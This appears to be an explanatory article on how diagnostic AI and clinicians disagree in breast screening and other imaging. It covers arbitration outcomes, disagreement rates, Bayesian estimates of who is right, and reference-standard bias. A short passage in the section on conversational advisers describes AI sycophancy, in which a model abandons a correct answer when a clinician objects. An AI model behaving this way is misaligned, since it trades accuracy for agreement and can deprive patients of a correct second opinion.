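# Disagreement between diagnostic AI and clinicians: who gives way, who is right, and how to settle it

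## What does it mean for a diagnostic AI and a clinician to disagree?

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in medical data, such as an X-ray, a tissue slide or a written case history, and returns a judgement about disease. Hospitals and screening programmes mostly use it alongside clinicians, who also judge the patient. The two disagree when their judgements point to different next steps. For example, the software may mark a mammogram (a breast X-ray) as suspicious while the radiologist sees nothing that needs another look. Someone then has to decide what happens to the patient, usually before anyone can know which was right.

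### A mammogram in Aberdeen

In May 2023 Yvonne Cook, a woman in her sixties from Aberdeen, went for a routine mammogram. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) offers one every three years and uses double reading, in which two readers assess the same mammogram. Each decides whether to recall the woman (call her back for further tests), and a set rule combines their decisions. If they disagree, the case is discordant and goes to arbitration, a further human reading by one person or a group that makes the final decision.

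Cook's screening service was also running GEMINI, an evaluation of a commercial AI system called Mia (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Mia assessed the same mammograms as the routine readers, who could not see its output. Senior readers saw it only when Mia had flagged a scan and routine reading had ended without a recall. Two or three of them then looked at the images again, with the suspicious areas outlined.

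Cook describes her case in the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. Staff at her recall appointment told her that the AI had picked something up. Under GEMINI's design, that means the routine readers had cleared her scan and the senior readers had then agreed with the AI. The consultant confirmed a small grade 2 tumour, and Cook had surgery that December.

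In most such disagreements, the senior readers dismissed Mia's flag. Among 10,889 women, Mia flagged 1,345 whom routine reading had cleared. The senior readers recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer, and dismissed the other 1,290 flags, most of them within half a minute. In just over half of the dismissals, the readers had checked the woman's earlier mammograms and seen no notable change. Mia did not consider earlier mammograms, so some of these disagreements arose because the readers used evidence that Mia did not.

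### Counting right and wrong calls

Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 and flags a case if its score is above a threshold called the operating point. The choice of operating point sets the balance between missed disease and false alarms. The table below shows this balance at one operating point for a hypothetical group of 10,000 women.

The table assumes 120 cancers, based on the UK government guidance *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers*, which gives about 9 cancers found at screening and 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened in England. (An interval cancer appears between a negative screen and the next scheduled one.) The table also assumes that the AI flags 80% of the cancers and clears 90% of the women without cancer. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma,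 Ng and colleagues, 2023) reports figures close to these for an earlier version of Mia at three English centres.

| | AI flags | AI clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| No cancer | 988 | 8,892 | 9,880 |
| Total | 1,084 | 8,916 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags, here 96 of 120, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears, here 8,892 of 9,880, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 96 of 1,084, or about 9%. The PPV is low because cancer is rare among women screened, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than detected cancers. A human reader who found the same 96 cancers but cleared 96% of the other women would flag about 490 women in all, with a PPV of about 20%.

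Lowering the AI's operating point would raise both numbers in the first column: more cancers found, and more women flagged for nothing.

### What job the AI has

In the arrangement closest to ordinary double reading, the AI replaces one of the two humans as an independent second reader, and its decision counts as a full reading. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with a Google system on past mammograms from two London centres. Disagreement is easy to see in this role because both decisions are recorded and there is a rule for what to do when they differ. GEMINI's live arrangement was a variant in which the AI was an extra reader after two humans had finished.

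An AI can also act as a prompt during reading, marking suspicious areas or showing a confidence score while the clinician is still deciding. Any disagreement then occurs in the clinician's mind. If the clinician overrules the prompt, the final report will differ from the AI's output. If the clinician drops a different first impression and accepts the prompt, the report will not show the disagreement unless someone recorded that impression.

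An AI used for triage determines how much attention a case gets, or how soon. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes a large Swedish trial in which software scored each mammography examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on the British LungIMPACT trial, which used AI to move abnormal chest X-rays up the reporting queue. A triage error can delay a reading or leave a case without a second reader, and it is noticed only if someone later compares the AI's label with the clinician's report.

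The newest role is the conversational adviser, a language model that lets a clinician describe a case, ask questions and raise objections. Radiologists have shown little enthusiasm for it so far. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites interview studies in which clinicians preferred buttons and alerts inside their reporting software to open-ended chat because they lacked time and trust.

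Unlike the other three, the conversational adviser may revise its answer when a clinician objects, because it composes each reply from the whole exchange. Sharma and colleagues describe Mia's output as deterministic, with a single prediction per case. A radiologist can ignore that prediction but cannot change it by objecting, so only the human side can give way. Revising the answer helps when the objection is sound, but when the conversational model was right the first time, the clinician may lose a correct second opinion simply by questioning it.

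Clinicians are therefore prone to automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept an automated answer without enough checking, including when it is wrong. AI models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to move towards the user's view at the expense of a correct answer.

### Four ways a disagreement can end

On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a woman has cancer, two readers who disagree cannot both be right, and they cannot both be wrong. The final decision follows one of them. That leaves four possible outcomes:

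- The AI is correct and the clinician heeds it.
- The AI is correct and the clinician overrules it.
- The clinician is correct and holds to their view.
- The clinician is correct and gives way.

A conversational model that drops a correct answer under pressure belongs with the second outcome, since the patient ends up in the same place.

GEMINI's numbers fit this scheme, except that the flags clinicians dismissed could not all be classified. For the 11 women with cancer, presumably including Cook, the AI was right and clinicians followed it. For the 44 women whom the senior readers recalled and who turned out not to have cancer, a correct human decision gave way, and the women went through further tests and some anxious days. Most of the 1,290 dismissed flags were surely false alarms, but some may have been early cancers. Nobody could say how many, because de Vries and colleagues did not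 yet have the three years of follow-up that would reveal interval cancers. To tell a good overruling from a bad one, a study needs a reference standard, meaning the evidence used to decide who was right, such as biopsy, follow-up or an expert panel, and this evidence arrives late for people whom everyone sent home.

A procedure for settling disagreements must be judged on all four outcomes, because always siding with the AI, or always with the clinician, does well on two of them. If the Aberdeen service had recalled every woman Mia flagged, it would never have overruled a correct warning, but recalls would have risen from about 490 to more than 1,800. If it had ignored Mia altogether, it would never have overturned a correct human decision, but it would have missed the 11 cancers at that screen. When a study reports only the extra cancers an AI found, or only the false alarms clinicians caught,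 readers cannot tell a careful procedure from one of these blanket rules.

### How often the two disagree

In mammography, Ridley (2020), in *Can AI be a second reader in breast cancer screening?*, reported on a simulation in which an AI and the first human reader disagreed on 18% of past examinations (7,333 of 40,588). The original pairs of human readers had disagreed on 3%. The 18% is best treated as approximate, because it comes from a conference presentation and the sensitivities and specificities reported with it fit a slightly lower rate. Later studies also found more disagreement with AI than between human readers, but at lower rates than 18%. In the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, on 275,900 examinations, replacing the second human reader with AI raised the share of cases needing arbitration from 3.3% to 12.3%. At the London centre where Warren and colleagues sent only disagreements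 to arbitration, the share rose from 3.9% to 9.4%.

Eye screening shows how much the disagreement rate varies even with a single product. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) used 6,904 fundus photographs (colour pictures of the back of the eye) from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists labelled every image independently, without seeing the AI's output. The researchers compared those labels with one another and with the output of a commercial system whose maker employs two of the paper's four authors. They did this for three diseases: age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina; diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes harms the retina's blood vessels; and retinal vein occlusion, a blocked vein.

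| Disease | AI and one specialist disagree | Two specialists disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 6.8–11.2% | 5.7–10.3% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1.8–2.3% | 0.9–1.7% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 7.3% | 0.2–0.3% |

Rates of disagreement may well be higher in everyday practice. The study left out images that a senior ophthalmologist could not classify either way, and any two readers are most likely to disagree about those.

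Disagreement rates are far higher in chest imaging, partly because there is more to disagree about. In LungIMPACT, the AI and the radiology report differed on 28,261 of 93,326 chest X-rays, or 30.3%, across nine categories of finding. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an AI's output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found some discrepancy in 84.0% of them. That count included differences over the number, size or location of small nodules. Discrepancies over nodules that could affect a patient's management occurred in 52.3% of scans. The radiologists disagreed with the AI even though they had seen its output before writing their reports.

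### Why the rate depends on the operating point

A little arithmetic explains much of this spread. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI flags, *h* the share the clinician flags, and *b* the share that both flag. The disagreement rate is then

*a* + *h* − 2*b*.

If an AI and a clinician flag different shares of the same cases, they must disagree on at least the difference between those shares, however skilled both are. When the AI flags 12% of cases and the clinician flags 5%, both can flag at most 5%, so the AI flags at least 7% that the clinician does not.

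For retinal vein occlusion, nearly all the disagreement consisted of extra flags from an AI deliberately set to be cautious. Baek and colleagues set the AI to catch 99% of disease, and it flagged about 11.9% of the images, while each specialist flagged 4.6% or 4.7%. The gap is a little over 7 points, close to the observed disagreement of 7.3%. A second specialist's label would have cancelled nearly every false flag.

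The disagreement rate depends partly on the AI's operating point. In GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues calculated that at a stricter operating point, Mia would have contested 896 of the routine decisions instead of 1,345 (8.2% of women instead of 12.4%) and flagged 10 of the 11 extra cancers. Because a service can lower the rate by changing this setting, and may miss a cancer as a result, the rate alone is a poor measure of the quality of either the AI or the clinician.

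Clinicians also have operating points, although theirs aren't written down. For macular degeneration, one of the Seoul specialists flagged 17.4% of the images and another flagged 7.8%, so they must have disagreed on at least 9.6% of them. Such differences affected the final decisions when Baek and colleagues simulated double reading, with the AI and two specialists deciding by majority vote. The three specialists without the AI found 84.5% of diseased images. When the AI replaced one of them, the two combinations that included the specialist who flagged the most images found 91.6% and 95.0%, but raised more false alarms. The combination without that specialist found 84.2%, probably because the other two specialists outvoted many of the AI's correct flags on images they had both missed.

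## When they disagree, who is more likely to be right?

Cancer is so rare in breast screening that when the radiologist and the AI disagree, whichever one clears the woman is usually right. Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a result given disease into the chance of disease given the result, can be used to estimate how often that reader is right.

### What a lone flag is worth

Suppose that 7 in every 1,000 women have cancer, and that a radiologist and an AI each have 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. If a woman has cancer, the chance that the AI flags her and the radiologist clears her is 0.85 × 0.15, or 12.75%. If she does not have cancer, the chance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%.

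The split is therefore about 2.7 times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a woman without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of cancer by this ratio, which takes them from 7 to 993 up to about 19 to 993. That is a 1.9% chance of cancer. The result is the same if the radiologist flags and the AI clears, because the two are equally good in this example. Among 100,000 women, the numbers are:

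| | Cancer | No cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 506 | 248 | 67% |
| Only one flags | 178 | 9,434 | 1.9% |
| Neither flags | 16 | 89,618 | 0.02% |

If a service always sided with whichever reader cleared the case, it would be right in 98% of disagreements but miss 178 of the 700 cancers. Always siding with the reader who flagged the case would mean recalling 53 women without cancer for every extra cancer found.

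The answer changes if the readers have different operating points, because a lone flag is more likely to be right when it comes from the reader with fewer false alarms. Suppose both find 80% of cancers, but the AI correctly clears 90% of women without cancer and the radiologist clears 96%. At the same cancer rate, a woman flagged only by the AI has a 1.2% chance of cancer, while a woman flagged only by the radiologist has a 3.0% chance.

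Figures from live screening are of the same order. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram and an AI system called Transpara read it independently, an arrangement that the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD had also used. A flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus conference. The published totals imply this split:

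| | Women | Cancers found | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and at least one radiologist flag | 362 | 92 | 25% |
| Only the AI flags | 861 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Only radiologists flag | 1,041 | 13 | 1.2% |

Neither the AI nor the clinicians had a better record when flagging alone. (The AI did flag one of the 13 women in the last row, but in the breast without the cancer.) In GEMINI, the Aberdeen evaluation, lone AI flags had a slightly lower yield of 0.8%.

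Pairs of human readers behave much the same way. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covers the English screening programme, reports that most of the extra women recalled by high-recall readers do not have cancer. Different high-recall readers also seem to recall different women.

### When both make the same mistakes

Real readers do not err independently. Let *m* be the share of cancers that both readers miss, and *f* the share of women without cancer whom both flag. Each reader in the first example misses 15% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of the other women. They therefore disagree on 0.30 − 2*m* of the cancers and 0.10 − 2*f* of the other women, and the chance of cancer in a discordant case is

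7(0.30 − 2*m*) / [7(0.30 − 2*m*) + 993(0.10 − 2*f*)].

Independence makes *m* 2.25% and *f* 0.25%. The table shows what happens when the readers' errors overlap more than that.

| | Chance of cancer if one flags | Chance of cancer if both flag | Cancers both miss, per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1.9% | 67% | 16 |
| Both miss 10% of cancers | 0.7% | 69% | 70 |
| Both miss 10% of cancers and wrongly flag 2% of other women | 1.2% | 22% | 70 |

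When the AI and the clinician miss the same cancers, the cases they disagree on are less likely to be cancer. The missed cancers end up among the cases both readers cleared, where rules for settling disagreements don't apply. Shared false alarms mainly affect the cases both readers flag. Two flags are much weaker evidence of cancer if both readers react to the same harmless shadows.

The German totals suggest that radiologists and the AI shared many false alarms. Radiologists flagged 1,298 women in whom nobody found cancer, and the AI flagged 1,121 such women. If these errors had been independent, about 95 women would have been flagged by both, but the actual number was 270. These data cannot show shared misses, because a cancer that all three readers missed was never counted.

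The evidence on cancers that both radiologists and AI miss is thinner. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that some lesions that are hard for radiologists to detect on mammograms are also hard for AI. It draws on *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* by Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), which tested two AI models on cancers that both human readers had missed. In a small pilot of ten cancers, *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, most radiologists got four wrong and the AI did poorly on two, including one of those four. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about one, so the pilot is weak evidence either way.

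Another approach compares what each side misses. van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, searched 1,829 past examinations and ended up with 26 cancers on which an AI and human readers had disagreed. The AI had missed 15 and the human readers 11. Fourteen radiologists then described the images without knowing which side had missed which cancer.

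The cancers the AI missed were smaller than those the human readers missed, with a median size of 9 mm against 21 mm. They were also harder to see. The 14 radiologists reported no visible lesion in 29% of their assessments of these cancers, against 16% for the cancers missed by humans. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that human readers had more often overlooked a lesion, while the AI had more often scored one too low. If so, the two sets of errors would be partly complementary. But 10 of the 11 human misses came from one centre, in Padua, and the radiologists agreed poorly with one another about what they saw.

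The studies conflict on how an arbitrator should use tumour size to decide whom to trust. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, also found that the cancers their AI missed were small, averaging 10 mm against 16 mm for all cancers. In the German study, however, the AI found 36 of the 39 smallest invasive cancers, while the average radiologist found 28. Overall, that AI missed 13 cancers, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The three studies tested different products and included few missed cancers, so any rule based on tumour size would have to be specific to a product and supported by more evidence.

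### Studies that counted who was right

Knowing which reader is more accurate overall helps surprisingly little in a particular dispute. On a yes-or-no question, any gap between two readers' accuracy comes entirely from the discordant cases. If they disagree on a share *d* of cases and the AI's accuracy is higher by *g*, the AI is right in

1/2 + *g*/(2*d*)

of the disagreements. An AI that is 2 percentage points more accurate than a radiologist and disagrees on 16% of cases is right in only 56% of them.

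A study from Singapore comes close to this example. In Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 radiologists read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They read them first alone and then, after a month's break, with the output of a commercial AI system called FxMammo. The published counts of disagreements fit only the second session, because only that session's figures give the AI the same sensitivity, 79.6%, in all three groups of radiologists. So in each disagreement, the radiologist had seen the AI's output and decided against it.

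| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discordant readings | 319 | 380 | 838 |
| AI right, all women | 55% | 63% | 67% |
| AI right, women with cancer | 157 of 223 (70%) | 215 of 275 (78%) | 502 of 599 (84%) |
| AI right, women without cancer | 17 of 96 (18%) | 23 of 105 (22%) | 58 of 239 (24%) |
| AI right, if 7 in 1,000 women had cancer | 19% | 23% | 25% |

The AI was right in most disagreements, even with consultants, and its advantage was larger against less experienced radiologists. But half the women in this sample had cancer. The last row, calculated from the published counts, changes only that share and keeps every error rate the same. The radiologists would then be right in at least three-quarters of the disagreements.

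The 55% and the 19% describe the same consultants and the same software, so readers can't tell much from either number about how good the AI is. The rows that separate women with and without cancer are more useful. Consultants who overruled the AI were usually wrong when the woman had cancer and usually right when she did not, but they do not know whether she has cancer when they make the decision.

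In a study of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones brittle, radiologists were usually right when most of them disagreed with an AI (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025, *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*). Seven radiologists looked for fractures in 336 X-ray images, first alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with a commercial AI that had no specific training in the disease. In 86 instances, at least five of the seven had initially disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of these, or 88%. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of the 76 and raised a false alarm in the other 24.

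The 88% figure, though, is for the majority view of radiologists, which cancels out many individual mistakes. A single radiologist was only slightly more accurate than the AI, classifying 84.6% of images correctly compared with 82.1%. At a hospital with one radiologist on duty, disputes should be much more evenly balanced than 76 to 10.

### When changing an answer pays

Although this AI was the less accurate reader, the share of images that the average radiologist read correctly rose to 91.6% in the round with its help. Readers can gain from a less accurate adviser if they mostly change answers that were wrong.

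Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give the exact condition, which they derived for experiments on how language models revise their answers. Let *a* be the share of initial answers that are correct, *h* the share of correct answers that the reader changes, and *b* the share of wrong answers that the reader changes. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always fixes it and changing a correct answer always spoils it. Accuracy therefore changes by

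(1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*,

which is positive only if

*b*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The selectivity of revision, *b*/*h*, is the rate at which the reader changes wrong answers divided by the rate at which they change correct ones. If 90% of the reader's initial answers are correct, this ratio must exceed nine for revision to improve accuracy.

Suppose a reader first gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, then hears objections and changes 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. This fixes 20 answers and spoils 45, so accuracy drops from 90% to 87.5%, even though wrong answers were four times as likely to change. To break even, the reader would have had to fix 45 of the 100 errors, making wrong answers nine times as likely to change as right ones. This ratio rises with initial accuracy. At 95%, wrong answers would have to be more than 19 times as likely to change for accuracy to improve.

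The rule depends only on how many answers change in each direction, so it applies to both clinicians and AI. It covers a radiologist who reconsiders after an AI prompt and a conversational model that reconsiders after a clinician's objection.

The radiologists in the brittle-bone study had a selectivity of about 15, well above the break-even value of 5.5. On average, each began with about 284 images right and 52 wrong. Between the two rounds, each corrected about 37 of the wrong answers (71%) and changed 13 of the correct ones to wrong ones (4.6%). Changes that brought a radiologist into agreement with the AI were correct 83% of the time, compared with 47% for changes away from the AI.

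Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since no group of radiologists read the images twice without AI. The rule also treats a missed fracture and a false alarm as equally bad, though patients and doctors may not. In a fracture-by-fracture count, the radiologists' false alarms fell from 59 to 36 on average, but the true fractures they found also fell, from 165 to 159 out of 206. The standard is even higher when a question has many possible answers, as most diagnoses do, because a reader can swap one wrong answer for another.

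### Disputes over a diagnosis

The largest body of evidence here on written case histories is VALID, a study at a public hospital in Johannesburg. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten commercial AI models from late 2025 the records of real inpatients, including scans and laboratory results. Panels of two specialists diagnosed 300 of these patients before seeing anyone else's diagnosis. Three AI models then scored the ward doctors' and the ten models' diagnoses from 1 to 5 against the panels'.

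The researchers picked 161 of the 300 cases because the ward and the models disagreed most about them, and the other 139 were a roughly random sample. The models averaged 3.01 on the discordant cases and the ward 2.39, compared with 3.20 and 2.63 on the random sample. The specialists tended to side with the models when the two disagreed. But both sides did worse on the discordant cases, and the models' lead was barely larger, which suggests that many of the disagreements arose because the case was hard.

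The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ward doctors because their notes often lacked a proper list of alternative diagnoses, which counted for a fifth of the score. But on the main diagnosis alone, all ten models still scored higher than the ward doctors in the discordant cases.

Bassett and colleagues then took the 20 cases with the widest gap between the expert panel and the models, ten from internal medicine and ten from paediatrics, and asked the two most senior panels to act as tie-breakers. Measured against the tie-breakers' diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original expert panels. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 3.29, compared with 2.57 for the expert panels. The estimated probability that a model was really better than the panels exceeded 95% only for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

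This result should worry anyone who treats an expert panel as the truth, but it does not show that the models are generally better than specialists. Selecting the 20 most extreme disagreements out of 300 concentrates any panel mistakes in the sample. The tie-breakers also saw both the panel's diagnosis and the models' diagnoses before deciding. A persuasive AI answer or a respected colleague's answer may have swayed them, and the study has no blinded tie-break for comparison.

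### How the reference standard can favour one side

Any count of who was right is only as reliable as its reference standard. In screening, the main weakness is that only recalled women get a biopsy. Of the 861 women in the German study whom only the AI flagged, the consensus conference recalled 149 and sent the other 712 home without further tests. Lehnen and colleagues treated all 712 as not having cancer, so the AI was automatically counted as wrong whenever the conference dismissed a flag that only the AI had raised. If just seven of those women had cancer, the cancer rate among the 861 would be 2.0% instead of 1.2%.

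This favours whoever makes the final decision, which is nearly always a human. It can also favour the AI, because the conference could see the AI's scores, and high scores may have led to biopsies and cancer diagnoses that some women would not otherwise have had.

Waiting for interval cancers helps, but an interval cancer does not prove that the earlier all-clear was a mistake. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that radiologists who reviewed the earlier mammograms from a Swiss programme judged that 31% of these cancers had potentially been missed and saw nothing abnormal in the other 69%. That split depends heavily on whether the reviewers know where the cancer later appeared. Location also matters when judging the AI, because a flag on the wrong breast, like the one in the German study, would count as a success if researchers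 checked only whether the woman had cancer.

When there is no biopsy, researchers rely on experts, who may share the habits of one of the parties. In the brittle-bone study, two paediatric radiologists decided the correct answers, using earlier images and clinical details that neither the AI nor the seven readers had. The extra information improved their judgement, but if radiologists in general tend to misread some feature of these unusual bones, these two would repeat the error and the AI would be marked wrong for disagreeing.

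Disease-enriched samples, in which researchers include far more sick patients than a clinic would see, distort the count in two ways. The first, already seen in the Singapore figures, is that a larger share of flags are correct because more of the patients are sick. In Sossavi and colleagues' enriched sample, 56% of the final decisions to flag a breast were correct (323 of 579). When they reweighted the results to a population in which 0.6% have cancer, this share (the PPV) fell to about 3%.

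People also read differently when disease is common, and reweighting cannot correct for that. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reread 758 screening examinations, half of them from women with cancer. They flagged 59%, while the original screening radiologists had flagged 34% of the same examinations. Among the 379 women without cancer, false alarms rose from 17 to 126. A study like that would make radiologists look wrong in many disputes that would not have arisen in ordinary screening. The Singapore radiologists, who were not told that the sample was enriched with cancer cases, showed little sign of this. Half the women in their sample had cancer, but they still cleared about 95% or more of those who did not.

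## What happens to a correct AI warning that clinicians contest?

When an AI flags a mammogram and a human reader does not, other humans usually make the final decision. These arbitrators dismiss most of the AI's false alarms, as intended, but also many of its correct warnings. Most of those correct warnings are about cancers that routine reading had missed and that the AI might have helped detect early.

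The best evidence comes from the second-reader study by Warren and colleagues, part of the British research programme AIMS (Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening). Clinicians arbitrated the disputed cases in this study, whereas several earlier studies of AI as a second reader had only simulated arbitration.

### How the AIMS study worked

The researchers took past mammograms from 50,000 women, half from each of two London screening centres. They left out about 4,400 women, nearly all because the AI could not process their images. For the remaining 45,602, they compared two versions of double reading. The human arm used the two human readers' original decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the output of Google's system.

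Each centre's own rule determined which cases went to arbitration. The first centre arbitrated only disagreements. The second arbitrated every case that either reader had flagged, so a panel there could reverse a flag that both readers had raised. Working in pairs, 22 readers from the two centres carried out 8,732 arbitrations across the two arms.

Each pair looked at the woman's current mammograms and any from her previous screening round, then at the earlier opinions. In the human arm, these were both readers' notes and sketches. In the AI arm, they were the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. So if the first reader had cleared the woman, the pair saw a colleague's all-clear next to the AI's flag.

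Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, a little longer than the NHS's three-year screening interval. These were 352 cancers found at the original screen, 136 interval cancers and 235 next-round cancers, found at the following screen. The original screen did not detect the last two groups, so an AI that flags them could in principle bring the diagnosis forward by months or years.

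### What the panels kept and what they dropped

Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and 34.0% of the next-round cancers. After arbitration, only 8.8% and 8.1% were still marked for recall. In the human arm, the percentages were much lower before arbitration, at 15.4% and 12.8%, and fell to 5.9% and 5.5% afterwards. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of women.

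| | Human arm: flagged, then recalled | Share dropped | AI arm: flagged, then recalled | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | 352, then 326 | 7% | 349, then 325 | 7% |
| Interval or next-round cancer | 51, then 21 | 59% | 124, then 31 | 75% |
| No cancer | about 3,900, then 1,570 | 60% | about 5,300, then 1,440 | 73% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm (473 against 403). After arbitration, the lead was nine (356 against 347). The final difference in sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. By the study's own test, replacing the second reader with AI was no worse than using two humans. It saved reading time but did not lead to earlier diagnosis.

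Forecasts that leave out arbitration can therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same AI at five British screening services. They calculated that, before arbitration, pairing it with one human reader would raise detection by 18% to 20% compared with two human readers. After arbitration, the gain at the two London centres was under 3%.

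In each arm, the panels dropped flags for interval and next-round cancers at nearly the same rate as false alarms (lower two rows of the table). They were good at keeping cancers that the original readers had recognised, but could barely pick out those that the original readers had not recognised. This was equally true of flags raised by humans and by the AI, so distrust of software cannot be the whole explanation.

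Warren and colleagues report that the panels reversed 93 of the AI's correct flags, of which 13 were for cancers found at the original screen, 28 for interval cancers and 52 for next-round cancers. The panels also reversed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false flags, or 74%. The AI had correctly flagged about 437 women with cancer, so the panels were about three and a half times as likely to reverse a false flag as a correct one. But for interval and next-round cancers alone, they reversed 80 of about 105 correct flags, or 76%, which is about the same rate as for false flags.

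The panels dismissed 25 false alarms for every cancer they dismissed. If they had accepted all 2,400 of the flags they rejected, the recall rate in the AI arm would have risen from 3.9% to about 9.2%. Fewer than 4% of the extra women recalled would have had cancer, compared with 20% of the women the panels did recall. Recalling the extra women would not have found all 93 cancers, because further tests can miss a tumour that is still very small or lies outside the area the AI marked.

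Even the flags that the panels dismissed were associated with a higher risk of later cancer. About 3.4% of them (excluding cancers found at the original screen) belonged to women who went on to have an interval or next-round cancer. The rate among all women in the study was 0.8%. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a Norwegian study of double reading without AI, found a similar pattern when human readers disagreed. Women whose flags were dismissed at a consensus discussion had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both readers had cleared.

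### Why the panels dismissed correct flags

Often the AI was right about the woman and wrong about the place. Experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked where the cancer was, or later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women. Warren and colleagues compared those locations with the AI's boxes:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| Only the wrong place | 36 |
| The cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
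| The cancer, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
| One of several cancers, but not all | 4 |

In the 36 cases in the first row, the panel correctly saw no cancer where the AI pointed, so calling these warnings correct overstates the AI's accuracy. The AI flagged 27% of the interval cancers if any flag on the right woman counts, but 16% if the box has to be on the cancer. For next-round cancers, the figure falls from 29% to 15%. Kelly and colleagues, who had exact cancer locations only for the same two London centres, report that 58% of the AI's flags for interval cancers were on the precise lesion.

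Other products can also give a screen an elevated score but mark the wrong region. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) covers women who had had breast surgery or had markers left in the breast after a biopsy. Ten of those with interval cancers had received an intermediate or high AI score at the earlier screen. The AI had marked the cancer in three of them and a different region in seven.

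Extra boxes may also have distracted the panels. The dismissed cancer cases had an average of 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for women without it. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a case in which the AI marked only the wrong place must contain at least one false box. Distraction also cannot explain the 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer and two trained readers looked at the right spot but still dismissed it.

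Earlier mammograms are a more likely reason in many of those cases. Google's system does not use them, but the panels did, and a shadow that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless. Of the 93 women, 75% had an earlier mammogram on file, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI arm. The readers reported that the earlier images changed their decision in about two-thirds of the cases that had them, only slightly above the 60% they reported for AI-arm cases generally. The earlier images may therefore have been no more persuasive than usual, but more of these women had them, and the reassurance they gave was false.

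The panels also had no way to tell a strong flag from a marginal one. The system scores each box, but it displayed only the boxes that passed the operating point, without their scores or the type of abnormality. A human colleague's notes and sketch usually gave the panel more information. Warren and colleagues suggest displaying a confidence value and the type of lesion, among other aids for arbiters.

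Cancer is also rare. Of the 8,732 arbitrations, 8,148 concerned women without it, so a panel that dismissed every case without looking would have been right 93% of the time. The imbalance was more extreme with the computer-aided detection software of the late 1990s and 2000s. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks that such software made. An older British trial of that software recorded 1.59 false marks per case, about 13 times as many as Google's system makes.

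After the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve said it was unreliable when a woman had earlier images, and twelve said it flagged too many calcifications, specks of calcium that are usually benign. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, though all had watched a ten-minute training video and worked through 100 practice cases with the answers. Readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of AI-arm arbitrations overall. That figure is weak evidence that distrust caused the dismissals, because someone who has just rejected a flag will naturally rate it poorly.

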